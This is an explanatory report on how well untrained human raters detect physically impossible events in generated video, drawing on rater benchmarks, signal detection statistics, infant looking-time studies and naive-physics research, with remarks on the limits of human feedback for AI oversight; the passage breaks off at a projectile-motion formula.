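# Can ordinary raters spot physically impossible events, and what this means for AI oversight

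## The question, the terms and how accuracy is measured

A video generator is an AI system that turns a written description or a starting picture into a short video. Developers and researchers ask people to judge the quality of these videos, including whether the objects in them could really move, touch and change as shown. These people, paid or unpaid, are called raters. An ordinary rater is one with no training in physics or in the task.

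How often ordinary raters notice physically impossible events is partly a question for psychology, which has long studied what people expect objects to do and what they fail to see. It also matters for AI oversight in general, because developers use human judgments to score and train systems in many fields where those judgments are hard to check. Physics is a convenient place to study the problem, since an experimenter who builds a scene in a simulator knows whether a ball went through a wall, while the rater sees only the clip.

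### Raters and what becomes of their verdicts

Raters usually work quickly. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, recruited 540 people through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge computer-made clips of possible and impossible events. Each person first saw eight possible scenes and learned that some later clips would show events that could not happen in the real world, but not what those events were. Each then scored 40 clips from 1 (most implausible) to 6 (most plausible), which took about seven minutes, or roughly ten seconds a clip including viewing, and paid a dollar. For a later and more realistic set of clips, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, used a four-point scale, showed each person at most 96 clips to avoid fatigue, and took the majority verdict of three people on each clip.

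Some "human raters" in these studies have more education or training than ordinary raters. *PhyMetric* (2026) drew its 50 annotators from academic groups at graduate level or above, with general backgrounds in science and engineering, and *PVBench* (2026) trained its annotators with detailed guidelines and examples. Their scores are weak evidence of what an untrained viewer would catch.

The simplest use of the verdicts is to score models against each other. In *PhysInOne* (2026), 34 people first watched a reference video of the correct outcome, then ranked a group of generated clips from most to least plausible, with no ties allowed. The researchers turned the ranks into points and averaged them for each model. One clip always ranks first, but it may still break a law of physics, as long as it does so less badly or less noticeably than the others.

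The other use is preference training, which means training a model to produce what raters score highly. Usually a rater sees two clips and picks the better one. Engineers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which clip a person would prefer. They then adjust the generator so that its clips earn higher predicted scores. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) takes this approach. *SkyReels-V2* (2025) has professional annotators mark one clip of a pair as better, worse or tied on motion quality. It keeps the two clips about equal in picture quality and match to the text, so that the label reflects motion. Neither kind of label measures physical correctness specifically. *Seedance 1.0* (2025), a developer's account of its own generator, lists three reward models: one for basics such as structural stability and match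 to the text, one for motion and one for looks. The motion model is used to reduce visible artefacts and make movement larger and more vivid. Physical correctness influences this kind of training only to the extent that it affects what raters like or notice.

Video is a small part of the practice. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the same loop for language models and agents. It gives reasons to expect human judges to introduce systematic error into the training signal, including limited attention and flawed reasoning. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that the human supervisor cannot judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a definition by Amodei and colleagues, who describe the problem as using a limited amount of human oversight effectively.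 AISI describes the general strategy as reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably, for instance by giving the judge an AI assistant or by having two strong models debate.

### What makes an event physically impossible

A physically impossible event is a depicted event that breaks a physical law under the conditions the scene shows, whether or not it looks odd. Because the definition depends on those conditions, nobody can identify an impossible event from the movement alone. In one scene from Bordes and colleagues, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick lies in the way, the ball has to hit it and change course, and a ball that carries straight on has passed through solid matter. If there is no brick, the ball should carry straight on, and a sudden swerve would be impossible.

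A physically impossible event is different from an unlikely or unfamiliar one. A tossed coin can land on its edge, so a rater who flags a clip of this as impossible has made a mistake, however understandable. When a car pulls away, a helium balloon inside it drifts forward, which surprises most people but violates no physical law. *BRITE* (2026), a test of whether generators can follow strange requests, covers many kinds of strangeness. Its prompts include a patient diagnosing a doctor, a cat that barks, a person who jumps off a cliff and floats upward, and shattered glass that reassembles itself. The patient diagnosing a doctor only goes against custom. The barking cat contradicts what people know about cats, but the sound violates no law of motion. The floating jumper and the reassembling glass are physically impossible, although *BRITE* puts them in separate categories, one for physical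 laws and one for changes to the flow of time.

Some cases are harder, and they show what the definition commits one to.

A film of melting ice played backwards shows a physically impossible event, even though the footage is real. The viewer sees a puddle in a warm room turn into a block of ice. To freeze, the water would have to give off heat to air warmer than itself, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out. (The law is statistical. Any single molecule could follow its reversed path, but the chance of all of them doing so together is so small that nobody will ever see it happen.) Reversed footage does not always show a violation. For example, a ball thrown straight up and caught looks much the same in either direction. Water freezing in a freezer tray does not violate the law either.

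Some possible events look impossible. A pen floating inside an orbiting space station seems to violate gravity, which is still nearly nine-tenths as strong there as on the ground, but the pen floats because it and the station are falling around the Earth together. The same floating pen would be impossible in a kitchen. If a close-up shows only the pen and a blank wall, the viewer can't know where it was filmed, so the right answer is "cannot tell".

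Conjuring tricks are harder to classify because the conjuror does something possible that looks impossible. The clearest rule is to count an event as possible if some process that obeys the laws of physics fits everything the clip shows. If a coin goes into a fist and the fist opens empty, the coin could have gone up a sleeve while the fingers covered it, so the event is possible and a rater who calls it impossible has been fooled. If the coin had vanished from an open palm in full view, no such process would fit, and the event would count as impossible.

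This rule creates a problem for some laboratory clips. In some of the tests by Riochet and colleagues, a screen rises in front of one object and drops to reveal two. A very sceptical viewer could suppose that someone slipped the second object in from behind. The researchers count the clip as impossible because they built the scene, and it contains nothing except what the viewer has seen. Eight practice clips give participants some idea of how the scenes work. Still, a few of the "errors" on such clips may come from viewers who noticed the change but found an ordinary explanation for it.

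The last case is a flawless synthetic clip, in which a glass falls off a table and breaks just as a real one would. The event is possible, so a rater who flags it because the clip looks artificial has raised a false alarm. For this reason, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Physion-Eval*, call the judgement of physical realism "origin-agnostic" and separate it from deepfake detection, where the only question is whether a machine made the film. Waxy skin can reveal that a clip is synthetic even when everything that happens in it is physically possible.

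### Wrong in kind and wrong in amount

Some violations are categorical, meaning that the event is of a kind that never happens. A viewer can recognise one, such as a ball ceasing to exist, without measuring distance or time. Bordes and colleagues build their test on four principles whose violation is categorical: objects continue to exist when out of sight (permanence), keep their shape and structure (immutability), move smoothly through space and time instead of jumping (continuity), and cannot occupy the same place as another object (solidity).

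Other violations are quantitative, meaning that the kind of event is familiar and only an amount is wrong. For example, a ball dropped from two metres reaches the floor in about 0.64 seconds. If a generator shows it falling under half of real gravity, it takes about 0.90 seconds, or about eight more frames at 30 frames a second.

The viewer also needs to know the scale. A fall of 0.90 seconds is right for a drop of four metres, so a rater who thinks the room is twice its actual size will see nothing wrong, and neither will one who thinks the clip is in slow motion. Because amounts are hard to judge by eye, *PVBench* scores clips by measuring the objects in them and uses people only to check the automatic scores.

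The boundary between the two sorts is not perfectly sharp. A dropped ball can rebound to 90% of its starting height, but a rebound to 110% would violate conservation of energy, even though the two bounces differ only in height. This report counts the impossible bounce as quantitative because bouncing is a familiar kind of event.

Viewers can see some violations directly, but have to infer others by comparing a later part of the clip with their memory of an earlier part. Riochet and colleagues tested this difference by making the same change happen either in the open or behind a screen. When objects appeared or vanished, raters' error rate was 18% in the open and 30% behind the screen. When objects jumped from one place to another, it rose from 28% to 47%, which is little better than guessing. The raters made quick judgements for a dollar a session, and more careful viewers might do better,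 but error rates were higher behind the screen for all three principles tested.

Viewers cannot detect some violations however closely they watch, because the relevant condition is not visible. In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) gave four video generators a starting image and a text that specified a property the image could not show, such as that the liquid in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses. Raters then scored each clip twice, once for whether the visible physics was plausible and once for whether the outcome reflected the stated property. Of 119 clips, 47 looked mostly or fully plausible, and 34 of those 47 ignored the property. One generator produced 21 of the 34, and its robots often barely moved, which made visible errors easier to avoid. Without that generator, half of the plausible-looking clips (13 of 26) ignored the property.

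In such a clip, tea that pours like water is physically possible if the rater judges the picture alone, and impossible only if the text counts as part of the conditions. Under the rating guidelines in *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), annotators judge physics by real-world laws, regardless of how well the clip matches its description. This rule is reasonable for comparing generators, but a rater who follows it will always pass the clip, even though the text says the liquid is molasses.

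### Hits, false alarms and what to do with them

Suppose a rater watches a series of clips and flags the ones that seem impossible. The hit rate, H, is the share of impossible clips that the rater flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of possible clips that the rater flags. Together, these rates fully describe the rater's performance, but either one means very little alone. For example, a rater can get a perfect hit rate by flagging every clip. A fair test therefore has to include both possible and impossible clips, and the experimenter has to know which is which.

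The plainest way to combine the two is Youden's J, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

J = H − F

At J = 0, the rater flags possible and impossible clips equally often and cannot tell them apart. At J = 1, the rater makes no mistakes. Negative values, down to −1, mean that the rater flags possible clips more often than impossible ones. The measure comes from medical testing, where the formula is sensitivity plus specificity minus one (Weisstein, *Youden's J Statistic*). This equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, because sensitivity is the hit rate and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate.

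J is easy to compute and explain, but it combines how well a rater can tell impossible clips from possible ones with how readily that rater flags clips. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s, can separate the two. It assumes that every clip gives the viewer some impression of wrongness. Impossible clips make a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap, because a subtle violation may feel fine and a possible clip may feel odd. The rater flags any clip whose impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

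From H and F one can then work out how far apart the two sets of impressions lie and where the threshold sits. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from an impossible clip and the average impression from a possible one. A d′ of zero means the rater cannot distinguish the two kinds of clip. The location of the criterion is given by c, which is zero for a rater who leans neither way, positive for one who is reluctant to flag clips and negative for one who flags them freely.

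In *Signal Detection Theory*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Wixted (2026) uses two imaginary people to show why the separation matters. Each has to say which faces in a series they have seen before. Person A has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16. Person B says yes much more readily, with rates of 0.98 and 0.50. A has the higher percentage correct, 84% against 74%, and also the higher J, 0.68 against 0.48. But d′ is about 2 for both, so on this analysis their memories are equally good and B just has a lower threshold for saying yes. Instructions can correct a low threshold, but a poor memory or a poor ability to recognise physically impossible events would need a different remedy.

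Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is free of the rater's bias only if both sets of impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread. They call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect, and yes-or-no answers cannot test it. d′ also cannot be calculated when a rater catches every violation or never raises a false alarm, because z is then infinite, so analysts first move such rates slightly away from 1 or 0. They will often need to do this when there are few clips and the violations are categorical and easy to spot.

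For example, if 100 of 1,000 clips contain a violation, a rater with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 flags 60 of the impossible clips and misses 40. The rater also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 possible clips, so only 60 of the 150 flags, or 40%, are right. J is 0.5 and d′ is about 1.5. The value of c is about 0.5, which means the rater is somewhat reluctant to flag. The rater judges 870 clips correctly, an accuracy of 87%, which is lower than the 90% a rater would get by flagging nothing.

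The odd result comes from prevalence, the share of clips that contain a violation. In the table, the rater is the same as before and only the prevalence changes.

| Impossible clips in 1,000 | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy | Accuracy if nobody flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 200 | 50 | 86% | 75% | 50% |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 90 | 40% | 87% | 90% |
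| 10 | 6 | 4 | 99 | 6% | 90% | 99% |

J and d′ are the same in every row, but accuracy rises as the rater's flags become nearly worthless. Accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence. A rater who looks trustworthy in a laboratory test where half the clips are impossible may raise mostly false alarms on a stream where violations are rare. The table also slightly overstates the rater's performance, because it uses the same hit rate in every row, while people tend to catch a smaller share of violations when these are rare.

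If the same rater, with the same d′, moves from a reluctant threshold to a neutral one, the hit rate rises to about 0.78 and the false-alarm rate to 0.22. In the batch with 100 violations, the rater now catches 78 of them but raises about 200 false alarms, and accuracy falls to 78%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a wasted check, which J does not take into account. *Binary diagnostic tests* gives the example of two tests that both have J = 0.6, one with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, the other with 0.7 and 0.1. In the same batch, the first test would catch 20 more violations and raise 180 more false alarms.

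Raters can be shown two clips side by side, one possible and one impossible, and asked which is which. They pick the one that seems more wrong, so their threshold for calling a clip impossible doesn't matter, and the percentage correct is a fair measure of accuracy. Preference training also uses pairs of clips, but both may be impossible, and the rater chooses the better clip rather than the physically possible one.

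### Why agreement is not correctness

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers commonly use agreement among raters instead. *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (2026) asked five annotators which of two clips had the better-looking human figure, and kept the cases in which four of them agreed. This is sensible for a question of taste, where the right answer is little more than what people prefer, but it can be badly misleading for a question of fact.

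If five raters independently judge a clip with a subtle violation, and each has a one-in-five chance of noticing it, at least four will agree that the clip is fine about 74% of the time and that it is impossible less than 1% of the time. A filter that keeps only strong majorities would then discard the disputed cases and fill the data with wrong answers that most raters agreed on.

Majority voting improves accuracy when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Bordes and colleagues report that people judged about 96% of their main set of clips correctly, but that figure is for majorities of three raters. If the raters' errors were independent, individual accuracy of about 89% would be enough to produce it. Voting lowers accuracy when each rater is more likely to be wrong. Under the same assumption, a majority of three would catch only about 10% of the violations that 20% of raters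 would notice.

Real raters are not independent either. They share beliefs about how things move, tend to look at the same part of the screen, and may share an attitude to the system they are judging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) suggests that even highly trained judges may assume a model is extremely competent because they are being paid to evaluate it, a possibility it says research on scalable oversight has rarely examined. If they do, adding more raters would make the panel more confident but no more accurate.

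*PhyMetric* treats the accuracy of the human majority as a ceiling on what any automatic judge could achieve when a video is visually ambiguous. That is fair if the evidence is missing from the picture, but people may also overlook evidence that is there. All 50 annotators could fail to notice that the ball that takes 0.90 seconds to fall two metres is falling too slowly, while a program that counted frames and knew the height of the table would detect the error.

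## Objects that vanish or pass through each other: violation of expectation

Ordinary raters should find categorical violations, such as a ball going through a wall, the easiest to catch, because from very early in life people seem to expect objects to be solid and to keep existing. Much of the evidence for this comes from violation of expectation, a method psychologists use with infants, who cannot answer questions. The experimenter shows an infant an impossible event and a closely matched possible one, and measures how long the infant looks at each. Psychologists take longer looking at the impossible event as a sign that the infant expected something else.

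### The rotating screen

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months do not try to lift a cloth and take the toy underneath, and concluded that they do not understand that hidden objects still exist. But an infant might know the toy is there and be unable to combine lifting the cloth with taking the toy. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman therefore designed a test in which the infant only has to look.

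They hinged a wooden screen to the floor of a small stage, like a drawbridge. The screen could rotate 180 degrees, from flat on the side nearest the infant to flat on the far side, and back.

First, 21 infants about five months old watched the screen swing back and forth with nothing behind it. Each trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, and trials continued until looking time had halved, which took about seven trials. This stage is called habituation. (Some later studies use a fixed number of trials instead, which is called familiarisation.) The experimenters then stood a bright yellow box behind the screen and let the infant see it.

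The test alternated two events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and returned. In the impossible event, the screen rose, hid the box, and kept going through the space where the box stood until the screen lay flat. It then returned to reveal the box intact. The experimenters created this illusion with two identical stages and a one-way mirror, switching the lights in mid-swing so that one stage replaced the other. Adults who did not know about the trick saw only a brief flicker. Two observers who could not see the stage watched the infant through peepholes and timed how long the infant looked at each event.

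The infants had just lost interest in the full swing, while the shorter swing was new to them. An infant who had forgotten the box and responded only to new movement should therefore have looked longer at the shorter, possible swing. Instead, the infants looked longer at the full, impossible swing on all three pairs of trials. To check whether infants simply liked bigger swings, the experimenters tested 22 others with the box beside the screen's path, where both swings were possible. These infants showed no overall preference, although those who saw the full swing first did look longer at it on the first pair.

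To find the event surprising, an infant has to expect both that the box still exists behind the screen and that the screen cannot pass through it. *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) describes a study by Spelke and colleagues that relied on the same two expectations. Four-month-olds saw a ball drop behind a screen, which was then removed to show the ball on the floor, below a gap in a raised surface. A ball wider than the gap could only have got there by passing through the surface, which the infants did not see and had to infer from where the ball ended up.

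### Knowledge or novelty

The main objection to the rotating-screen result is that infants do not always prefer what is new. An infant who has not finished taking in an event may prefer to keep looking at it. If enough of the 21 infants were still at that stage, they would have looked longer at the full swing because it was familiar, not because it was impossible.

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, set out to separate the two explanations. They habituated 36 infants in three groups: one to the full swing with no box, one to the swing that stopped at the box, and one to the impossible swing. Every infant then saw all three events, plus a short swing with no box. Each kind of swing was therefore familiar to some infants and new to others. The researchers modelled looking time as

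looking time = L ± S ± B ± P

where L is the infant's general level of looking, S is the effect of a change in the swing since habituation, B is the effect of a box appearing or disappearing since habituation, and P is the effect of the event being impossible. Each effect is added if the change or impossibility is present and subtracted if it is absent. If infants look longer at impossible events because they are impossible, P should be positive. S and B explained a good deal of the variation in looking, and adding P explained practically nothing more (p = 0.92). In the group that repeated the 1985 conditions, infants looked at the possible event for 18.7 seconds on average and at the impossible one for 13.9, the reverse of the original result, although the difference was not statistically significant.

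This is a serious objection, but only 12 infants repeated the original conditions. Bogartz and colleagues divided them into five who preferred the familiar swing and seven who preferred the new one, and found the 1985 result in the five and its opposite in the seven. But they sorted the infants partly by the looking times they wanted to explain, so some such pattern was likely. They argue, from a correlation with total looking time, that the preferences are more than chance. Familiarity also doesn't easily explain the 1985 control experiment, in which the full swing was just as familiar but infants showed no overall preference for it.

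Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), who defend the method in *The violation of expectation paradigm*, agree with critics that familiarity and other low-level processes can affect looking, so longer looking does not by itself prove that an infant has a particular expectation. They examine several low-level explanations for particular findings and argue that none is adequate.

Pooled data give the defenders some support. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Within the same experiments, it compared how long infants looked at unexpected versus expected events, and at a new but expected event versus the last familiar one. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event and about 1.7 seconds longer at the new but expected one. If surprise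 were only a response to novelty, the same factors should predict both effects, but they did not. Older infants responded less to unexpected events, while the response to new events did not change with age. Habituation increased the response to new events but did not affect the response to unexpected ones.

That is evidence that novelty is not the whole explanation, but it does not settle the doubts about the rotating-screen study, which is not in the pool. The pool also includes studies of how infants expect people and other agents to behave. One of two checks for publication bias suggested that some weak results were missing.

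Other evidence is mixed. *Stable individual differences in infants' responses to violations of intuitive physics* (2021) reports that infants' responses to violations at 11 months were related to their responses at 17 months, while their responses to expected events were not. General attentiveness can't easily explain that difference. But Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, looked for signs of surprise in the pupils of 9- to 10-month-olds and found no clear effect across physical and social events. *ManyBabies 5*, a large-scale study, examines whether infants shift from preferring the familiar to preferring the new, as Bogartz and colleagues' explanation supposes. It does not test impossible events, so it can show whether their explanation is plausible in general but not whether it is right about the screen.

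Even if the defenders are right, looking times are little help in estimating how often anyone would catch a violation. The average effect in the pooled studies is about 0.29 standard deviations, so an infant looks longer at the unexpected event only about six times in ten. We can't calculate a hit rate or false-alarm rate from that. The studies are more useful for learning which expectations people have, and infants and adults largely agree on these. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* reports that infants look longer at many of the events that adults rate as surprising.

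### Four principles about objects

These expectations match the four principles that Bordes and colleagues test. For each principle, the table gives an example of a violation and of a physically possible event that looks much like it.

| Principle | In brief | A violation | A possible event that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Objects do not appear from nothing or cease to exist | A screen rises in front of one ball and drops to reveal two | The second ball was there all along, hidden directly behind the first |
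| Continuity | Objects do not jump from place to place | A ball rolls behind one post and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them | One ball stops behind the first post and an identical ball starts from behind the second |
| Solidity | Solid objects do not pass through each other | A ball rolls through a brick | A ball rolls past behind a brick |
| Immutability | Rigid objects do not change shape | A cube goes behind a curtain and comes out as a cone | A box turns and shows a differently coloured side |

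The principles of continuity and permanence overlap. If a ball vanishes on the left and one appears on the right, the first ball may have jumped, which violates continuity, or it may have ceased to exist and a new one come into existence, which violates permanence. A rater can't tell which from the clip, but doesn't need to in order to judge the event impossible, because both are.

Immutability is the least straightforward, since some objects do change shape, as when ice melts or paper crumples. Even a rigid object looks different when it turns, moves away or passes into shadow, so the viewer has to separate a change in the object from a change in how it looks. Infants also seem to grasp immutability later. Riochet and colleagues, summarizing the infant research, put permanence and continuity at two to four months and constancy of shape at ten to twelve.

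### Adults and hidden changes

Riochet and colleagues adapted the infant method for adults and machines in IntPhys, which tests permanence, continuity and constancy of shape. Each principle has its own block of 3,600 short films. The films come in sets of four, made by combining two beginnings with two endings. In a permanence set, for example, each film starts with one or two objects and ends with one or two, and it is impossible if the number changes. Every frame of an impossible film also appears in a possible one, so a viewer can identify the impossible films only by noticing that the beginning and ending don't fit together.

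Each film received plausibility scores from two of the 540 online participants. Half of the films show impossible events, so guessing would give an error rate of about 50%.

| Principle | Errors, change in the open | Errors, change behind a screen | Behind a screen, still objects | Behind a screen, moving objects, one change | Behind a screen, moving objects, two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
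| Permanence | 18% | 30% | 31% | 29% | 30% |
| Constancy of shape | 22% | 30% | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Continuity | 28% | 47% | 39% | 51% | 52% |

Riochet and colleagues do not say how they turned the scores into errors, or how many of the errors were misses and how many false alarms. If the error rate is the share of wrong verdicts, Youden's J is one minus twice the error rate. Hiding the change would then lower J from 0.64 to 0.40 for permanence, and from 0.44 to 0.06 for continuity.

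Some of these errors probably have little to do with physics. Participants were wrong 13% of the time even when a single motionless object appeared or vanished in plain view. An attentive viewer could hardly miss that, so some of these errors must come from haste, confusion about the task or careless clicking. But the error rate was 32% when the same kind of change happened behind a screen, so carelessness cannot explain all the errors. People often miss even large changes when an interruption hides them, a failure known as change blindness.

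People did worst on the continuity films with moving objects, where they scored no better than chance. (The paper's tables show this result for hidden objects, though its discussion refers at one point to visible ones.) A jump in full view is obvious, but when an object jumps behind a screen, the viewer sees only that it comes out too early, too late or in the wrong place. So although the jump is impossible whatever its size, the viewer can notice it only by judging the object's speed and working out when and where it should reappear.

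In the films with two changes, the second reverses the first, so an object might vanish behind the screen and later return. When the changes were hidden, the error rate was almost the same for two changes as for one. This gives little support to Riochet and colleagues' suspicion that participants, who had ten seconds per film, compared the number of objects at the start and the end and missed what happened in between.

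### Better conditions and better scores

Bordes and colleagues thought the artificial screens in IntPhys had made people do worse. For IntPhys 2, they built more realistic scenes in which the object goes out of view for a while, either because the camera turns away or because a cup, a sheet of cloth or a rising hot-air balloon hides it. They also added tests of solidity, the principle that objects can't pass through each other. The 1,416 clips last about ten seconds each and again come in matched sets of four.

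The annotators, hired through a company, first watched ten clips and learned that everything in them was physically plausible. They then learned that some of the remaining clips might contain errors. The majority verdict of three annotators was right for 96.4% of the 1,012 clips in the main set (36 wrong verdicts) and 92.4% of the 344 in the held-out set (26 wrong verdicts). The held-out set is harder, and its answers are not public.

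People did best on permanence, with at least 99% correct whether or not the camera moved. They did worst on immutability with a moving camera, at 90%. It seems easier to notice that an object has disappeared than that it has changed while the camera was pointing elsewhere.

These figures are much better than the ones from IntPhys, but several features of the experiment helped to raise them.

One possible reason for the difference between the two studies is the majority vote. If annotators' errors were independent, a single annotator would score about 83% on the held-out set, compared with the 89% already given for the main set. But voting cannot explain the whole difference, because three independent votes would reduce a 30% error rate only to about 22%.

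The warning also matters because it had annotators looking for errors from the start. A person who rates a clip for beauty or for how well it matches a description has not been told to check whether objects persist. Bordes and colleagues did not test an unwarned group, and IntPhys participants were also warned, so we can't tell from either study how much difference the warning makes. The ten plausible clips probably helped too, by showing annotators what normal events look like in the simulator. Without them, people might have flagged more clips just because the graphics looked odd.

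Each annotator also saw all four versions of a scene, two possible and two impossible, so the 96 clips per person covered 24 scenes. The clips came in random order, but someone who has watched a ball bounce off a brick is well prepared to notice when the same ball goes through the same brick. Raters of AI-generated video rarely have a correct version for comparison.

Finally, the researchers staged every violation to be clear. They describe their aim as a test that is hard for models but "easy to solve by humans", and they checked that each impossible version plainly broke a principle and that the tasks agreed with human judgements of plausibility. That makes sense for a test of AI models, but a violation that most people missed would have been a poor candidate for inclusion, so the human score partly reflects a selection that a video generator's mistakes don't go through.

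AI models scored higher on IntPhys than on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA, a model from Meta, learns by predicting missing parts of ordinary videos, and its "surprise" is the difference between what it predicts and what the video goes on to show. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) found that V-JEPA picked out the impossible film in a pair 98% of the time on IntPhys, and equalled or beat the online participants on all three principles. On IntPhys 2, where guessing gives 50%, Bordes and colleagues measured about 54% for V-JEPA and just under 58% for the best model they tried. Those scores date from mid-2025 and the models are now several generations old, so the scores don't show how well an AI judge would do today.

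### How good the best case is

Ordinary people are good at catching categorical violations under favourable conditions. A single viewer who has been warned, sees one clear violation at a time and has matched clips to compare probably gets 83% to 89% of clips right, and a panel of three gets 92% to 96%. Under worse conditions, accuracy can fall a long way even when the violations involve the same principles. Participants in IntPhys also knew that some films were impossible, but they were still close to chance when a moving object jumped behind a screen. The two studies used different scenes, raters and procedures, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each.

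Even the better scores may not be good enough where violations are rare. Suppose a panel's errors on the held-out set were split evenly, so that it caught 92.4% of impossible clips and wrongly flagged 7.6% of possible ones. In a batch of 1,000 clips with ten violations, the panel would catch about nine and raise about 75 false alarms. Only 11% of its flags would be correct.

Both studies also tested a favourable case, because the raters had correct beliefs about what is possible. Almost every adult knows that a ball cannot pass through a brick or turn into two balls, so the errors came from failing to see, remember or report the impossible event. With other kinds of motion, people can watch carefully and remember everything but still judge wrongly, because they are mistaken about what should happen.

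## Mistaken beliefs about motion, and when they mislead a viewer

Psychologists use the name naive physics for people's untaught beliefs about how things move. Many of these beliefs are right, but some are mistakes that many people share and that carelessness does not explain. The best-known example involves a ball in a curved tube. In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) gave 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and asked how each ball would move once nothing forced it to curve.

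A ball that leaves a curved tube travels in a straight line. Inside the tube, the wall keeps pushing the ball sideways, which bends its path. When the ball leaves, the push stops and the ball continues in the direction it had at the exit. According to *Naive physics*, a Christian Science Monitor report on an experiment with 47 students, 33% drew the ball still curving after it left a C-shaped tube, and 51% made this kind of error with a spiral tube. Only 15 of the students had never studied physics, so at least nine of those who got the spiral wrong had taken a physics course.

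People also often misjudge how an object falls when it is dropped from something that is moving. A ball that falls from a walker's hand keeps the walker's forward speed. If the walker is moving at 1.5 metres a second and lets go at a height of one metre, the ball lands nearly 70 centimetres ahead of the point of release. Many people expect it to land directly below that point. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on intuitive physics, many people choose the wrong path for a cannonball dropped from a flying blimp. The belief may come from experience, because the ball does fall straight down from the walker's point of view.

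In the pendulum problem, someone cuts the cord while the ball is swinging. At the lowest point the ball is moving horizontally, so it flies off sideways and curves towards the ground. At either end of the swing it is at rest for an instant, so it drops straight down. Anywhere else, it keeps moving in the same direction at first, and gravity bends its path. With a cord 1.5 metres long that swings 35 degrees to each side, the ball passes the lowest point at about 2.3 metres a second. If the cord is cut there and the floor is a metre below, the ball lands about a metre to the side.

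Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, gave 32 students four diagrams of a pendulum at different points in its swing and asked them to draw the path the ball would take if the cord were cut. Only seven students (22%) drew roughly correct paths, and two got all four exactly right. Twelve drew the ball leaving in a straight slanting line, as if gravity did not curve its path. Two drew it flying outwards along the line of the cord, one drew it dropping straight down every time, and the other ten followed no clear pattern.

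### Drawing, watching, catching and explaining

In these experiments people looked at a diagram and had to predict the motion. A rater watching a clip sees the motion and only has to recognise whether it is wrong. Predicting a motion, recognising a wrong one, acting on a motion (for instance, by catching a ball) and explaining why things move as they do are separate abilities, so someone who is bad at one may be good at another. A person who checks a written claim, such as "the parcel will land directly below the point where the drone released it", has to predict the motion, and perhaps explain it, without seeing anything move.

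Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, tested whether seeing the motion helps. Using the curved tube, they asked people to choose the ball's natural path from several alternatives, shown either in motion or as still pictures. Adults chose correctly more often when they saw the motion. Both conditions offered ready-made paths, so the improvement can't have come from not having to draw. Asking people to imagine the motion did not improve their choices among the still pictures.

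Some women wrongly chose a curved path even when they saw it in motion, and with still pictures women chose a curved path more often than any other path. Men did better in both conditions, and formal physics teaching could not explain the difference.

Smith and colleagues, discussing this experiment and a later one, point out that people did better only when they saw the whole event, including the ball's natural changes of speed after its release. Seeing an object follow the drawn path at a constant speed did not help. A video normally shows the whole event, so a rater should have an advantage over the students who worked with diagrams.

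People can also show knowledge when they act on a motion that they don't show when they draw it. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* replicated the curved-tube error and found that people were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball as it came out. But people don't always act correctly at first. Hecht and Bertamini (2000), in *Understanding Projectile Acceleration*, describe an experiment in which children on a moving conveyor belt had to drop an object onto a target. The children initially let go directly above the target, as if the object would fall straight down, though they soon learned to let go earlier.

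### One pendulum, three tasks

Smith and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they gave the same students the same physical problem in three forms. The students did two computer tasks and then a drawing task. In both computer tasks, a ball swung on a cord. In the catching task, a picture of a knife marked where the cord would be cut, and the student moved a bucket sideways to catch the ball. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still and the student chose when to cut the cord. The screen hid the ball's path after the cut and showed only whether the ball landed in the bucket. Each computer task had 48 arrangements, and the students did each one five times.

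The researchers compared the students' choices with a model that used Newton's equations for a ball in flight:

x(t) = x₀ + vₓt

y(t) = y₀ + vᵧt − ½gt²

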